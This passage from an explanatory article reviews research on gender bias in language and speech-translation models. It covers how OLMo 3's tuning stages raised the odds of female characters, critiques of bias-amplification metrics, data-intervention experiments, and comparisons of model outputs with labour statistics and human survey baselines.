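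Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. An odds ratio of 3.14 doesn't mean that women appear 3.14 times as often. The effect on their share depends on where it started, as these calculated examples show:

| Women's share in the base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
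| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The increase over the base model is clear, since all three confidence intervals lie well above 1. The differences between the later stages are less certain. The interval for supervised tuning (1.72 to 3.11) overlaps with the one for RLVR (2.14 to 4.62).

Here too the base model needed a different prompt, which ended with the opening words of the story. That could account for part of the first increase, but not for any difference between the three tuned stages, which shared the same prompts.

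Occupation affected a character's gender far more than tuning did. Compared with artists, the odds that a character was female were about eight times as high for secretaries and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters. Tuning made female characters more common throughout but did not change the stereotypical order of the occupations, much as it had in OLMo 7B.

Tuning also changed how varied the stories were, which a count of characters does not measure. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the base model's stories about women were somewhat more varied in content than those about men. Tuning increased variety much more for the stories about men, and after each tuning stage the stories about women were less varied by roughly half a standard deviation.

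### Why "amplification" fits OLMo 3 poorly

The rise in female characters would count as amplification only if the tuning data already leaned towards women. Gadhia and colleagues found little sign of such a lean in the 2.1 million examples used for supervised tuning. Female words such as "she", "mother" and "queen" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, or about 52% of the two combined. Mentions of the 15 occupations leaned mostly towards men. They conclude that neither pattern accounts for the rise in female characters.

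However, the count of occupations used the users' messages in the examples, whereas developers usually train a model to produce only the answers. If the answers mention more women than the messages do, this count would not detect it.

The 2017 comparison doesn't fit the later training stages, even in principle, because they don't train the model to imitate a body of text. DPO depends on the contrast between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Suppose 40% of the people in the preferred answers are women, compared with 30% in the rejected ones. Both sets lean towards men, but "she" appears more often in the preferred answers, so training can push the model towards "she", and the method has no mechanism to stop that shift at 40%. This may have happened to OLMo 7B, whose preferred answers were less male than its rejected ones.

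In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from rewards for its own answers, so there may be no human-written answers in which to count mentions of women. A researcher could count mentions of each gender in the questions, but rewarding correct answers does not train the model to reproduce that split.

The 2017 score would also depend heavily on which occupations the study included. In the table above, a rise from 20% to 44% counts as a fall in bias of .24, while a rise from 80% to 93% counts as an increase of .13. The score would therefore show a reduction for a list with many male-leaning jobs and amplification for a list with many female-leaning jobs, even though tuning had multiplied the odds by the same number in both cases. It is more accurate to describe the result as a general shift towards female characters.

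Gadhia and colleagues did not count occupations in the OLMo 3 base model's training data. Their study therefore shows how tuning changed the model, but not whether the base model amplified the bias in that data.

### Changing the data or the model

Counts in training data and output can show that the two are related, but not that one causes the other. With open data, researchers can test for causation by changing the text and training the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with two sizes of OLMo 2 in *Rewriting History*.

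Researchers started from a partly trained model and altered the next batch of its training text. In documents that mentioned a profession for which the model showed bias, they replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the other gender. They trained the model on the altered batch and compared it with copies trained on the original batch.

The test used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", followed by a question about whom the pronoun refers to. Before the pronoun swap, the model did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype. The swap narrowed that gap for both model sizes and for male and female stereotypes.

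Since the pronouns were the only difference between the batches, the co-occurrences must cause part of the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim that the co-occurrences are the only cause. Their experiment covered at most a few hundred steps early in training, so the model had already learned from a large amount of unaltered text. The test measures errors in understanding a sentence, so it doesn't show how much a given change in the data would change what the model writes.

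Training a model from scratch on several versions of its data would be a more complete test, but it takes a lot of computation. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using very small models, whose results correlated with those of BERT across several methods of reducing bias. This cut training from over 500 hours on a graphics processor to under 30. The study used the small models to test how gender imbalance in training data affects bias.

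*Seq vs Seq* (2025) does the opposite experiment, keeping the data constant and changing the model. It compares pairs of models trained on the same public text. One model in each pair was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and the other to predict the next word. Given sentences about people in various occupations, the models that fill in hidden words used gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the next-word models. Both kinds favoured male pronouns, but the next-word models did so slightly more. In general, larger models used more female pronouns.

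Models trained on the same text can produce different gender splits. Some of the difference may come from the test, because the researchers had one kind of model fill in a blank but had to compare the probabilities of whole sentences for the other.

### Speech translation

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* similarly compares two designs for speech translation systems. The systems all learned from one public collection of recorded talks and their translations, but they did not closely follow the term-by-term patterns in that data. To translate "I have become a student" from English into Italian, a system must choose between "diventato" for a male speaker and "diventata" for a female speaker.

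The more accurate design often produced the form that was less common in the training data. This was true of 88% of its feminine translations in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian. About nine in ten masculine translations matched the more common form, but the masculine was more common for most terms anyway.

The recordings explain much of this, because the system could use the speaker's voice. It chose the correct form for roughly 80% of the feminine terms and over 90% of the masculine ones. In Spanish, 55% of the system's choices were masculine, while the masculine form had an average share of 68% in the training data. This difference is not evidence of reduced bias. The accuracy figures imply that about half of the test terms referred to women, so a perfect system would have chosen the masculine form only about half the time, an even larger drop from 68%.

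To find out what the systems would prefer without a voice, the researchers replaced the information from the recording with zeros. The results depended on the design:

| Design | Masculine share in training data | Preference for masculine forms without audio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | .68–.71 | .74–.81 |
| Conformer | .68–.72 | .63–.64 |

The Transformer amplified the overall masculine tendency of its training data, while the Conformer weakened it. The masculine form "diventato" had a share of .57 in the training data, and the Transformer's preference for it without audio was .85. When given a recording of one woman, the Transformer assigned the feminine form "diventata" a probability of .99.

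The figures without audio come from an artificial condition that was absent from the systems' training, so they may not reflect ordinary behaviour. They still show that two designs trained on the same data can differ in whether they amplify a bias. They also show that a model's internal preference need not appear in its output when the input provides better evidence.

### Labour statistics as the baseline

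The conclusions about both generations of OLMo change when the baseline is labour statistics instead of the training data. Women make up a smaller share of most occupations in Dolma than in the US workforce. The OLMo 7B base model underrepresents women by 8.5 points relative to Dolma, so it underrepresents them by even more relative to the workforce. The SFT version comes closer to the workforce figures, while the Instruct version overrepresents women in most occupations.

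Even the base model of OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce in that job would suggest, in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered before choosing 15. Each stage of tuning widened the gap, except in the most male-dominated jobs, and so made the model less accurate relative to the workforce. The same stages moved the model's output closer to an equal split for male-leaning jobs and further from it for female-leaning ones.

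Some occupations only loosely match the official categories. Gadhia and colleagues had to compare entrepreneurs with a residual category of managers, and scientists with everyone in scientific occupations. They use the statistics as a point of reference and do not suggest that models should match them.

### Human answers as the baseline

Researchers often compare the output of commercial models with what people say, because the models' training data are secret. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, tested six models in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. The prompt told the model it was a hiring manager who had just hired "Candidate A" and gave only the candidate's sex. The model then rated the candidate on a standard 100-item personality questionnaire.

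The main result is about emotionality, which covers traits such as anxiety and sentimentality. Choi and colleagues subtracted the average rating for men from the average rating for women and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings. They compared this with the difference between women's and men's self-descriptions in a 48-country survey.

| Model and language | Difference in the model's ratings | Difference in local self-reports | Difference in US self-reports |
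|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Korean | 2.04 | .41 | .98 |
| GPT, Korean | .93 | .41 | .98 |
| Gemini, Chinese | .80 | .65 | .98 |
| Syn-Pro, Japanese | .54 | .47 | .98 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | .11 | .65 | .98 |

(The local figure for Chinese comes from Hong Kong, because the survey did not include mainland China.)

Claude's result in Korean is five times the Korean figure and twice the American one, so it counts as amplification by either standard. GPT's result in Korean is more than double the Korean figure but slightly below the American one, so whether GPT amplifies or reduces the difference depends on which country's figure is the baseline. The Korean prompt is a reason to use the Korean figure, but a model trained mainly on English text might be reproducing what that text contains.

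Choi and colleagues distinguish four patterns. "Amplification" means a larger difference than in the human data, "suppression" means a smaller one, and "concordance" means a close match. "Reorganization" means that the parts of the total don't match the human data, though the total itself may. Syn-Pro, a model built for the Japanese market, came close to the Japanese total, but it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality and slightly reversed the difference in anxiety.

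The human and model figures measure different things, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, because people described themselves while the models guessed at a stranger. The effect sizes are also hard to compare because each gap between women and men is divided by a standard deviation. The human standard deviation reflects differences between people, but the model's reflects only variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, which may be much smaller. A gap of .2 points gives an effect of .4 if the standard deviation is .5, but an effect of 2 if it is .1. Choi and colleagues report that other ways of calculating the effect left the overall pattern intact, but "five times the human difference" need not mean that the model's ratings of women and men were five times as far apart.

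The form of the question also affects the results. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually performs 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models the same questions, then had them write scripts and other media about someone in each role.

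The direct answers followed the survey closely, with an average correlation of .81 for the five general-purpose models. The media contained many more men. On average, the direct answers implied that men made up 44% of the people in these roles, but 66% of the main characters were men. For cooks, the figure went from 16% to 79%. (The percentages for direct answers are approximate, because Kazemi and colleagues had to convert replies such as "most often done by men" into numbers.)

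In India, Kenya and Nigeria, the shift was small and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English. It was about twice as large in Swahili and much larger in Hindi and Yoruba, but there was no shift in Hausa.

Men's share was higher in the media than in the survey for 19 of the 22 roles. Kazemi and colleagues also cite studies of film and television in which about 75% of characters are men. The average of 66% is lower than that, although nine roles reached or exceeded 75%.

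These results seem to contradict those for OLMo 3, whose stories had a higher share of women than the workforce does. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found similar results to OLMo 3's. They suggest that the difference comes from naming a role, nationality and language in the prompt, and from how each study identifies a character's gender. Their roles also include household tasks, for which there are no comparable labour statistics.

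Tuning data may affect the direction of the shift. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only one of the eight whose median shifted towards women. Its developers had tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built from the same base model, shifted strongly towards men.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that most characters in the other models' media are male because the models' training data includes entertainment media with the same imbalance. Checking this for GPT-5.1, one of the models they tested, would require counting the male and female characters in its training text, which OpenAI has not published.
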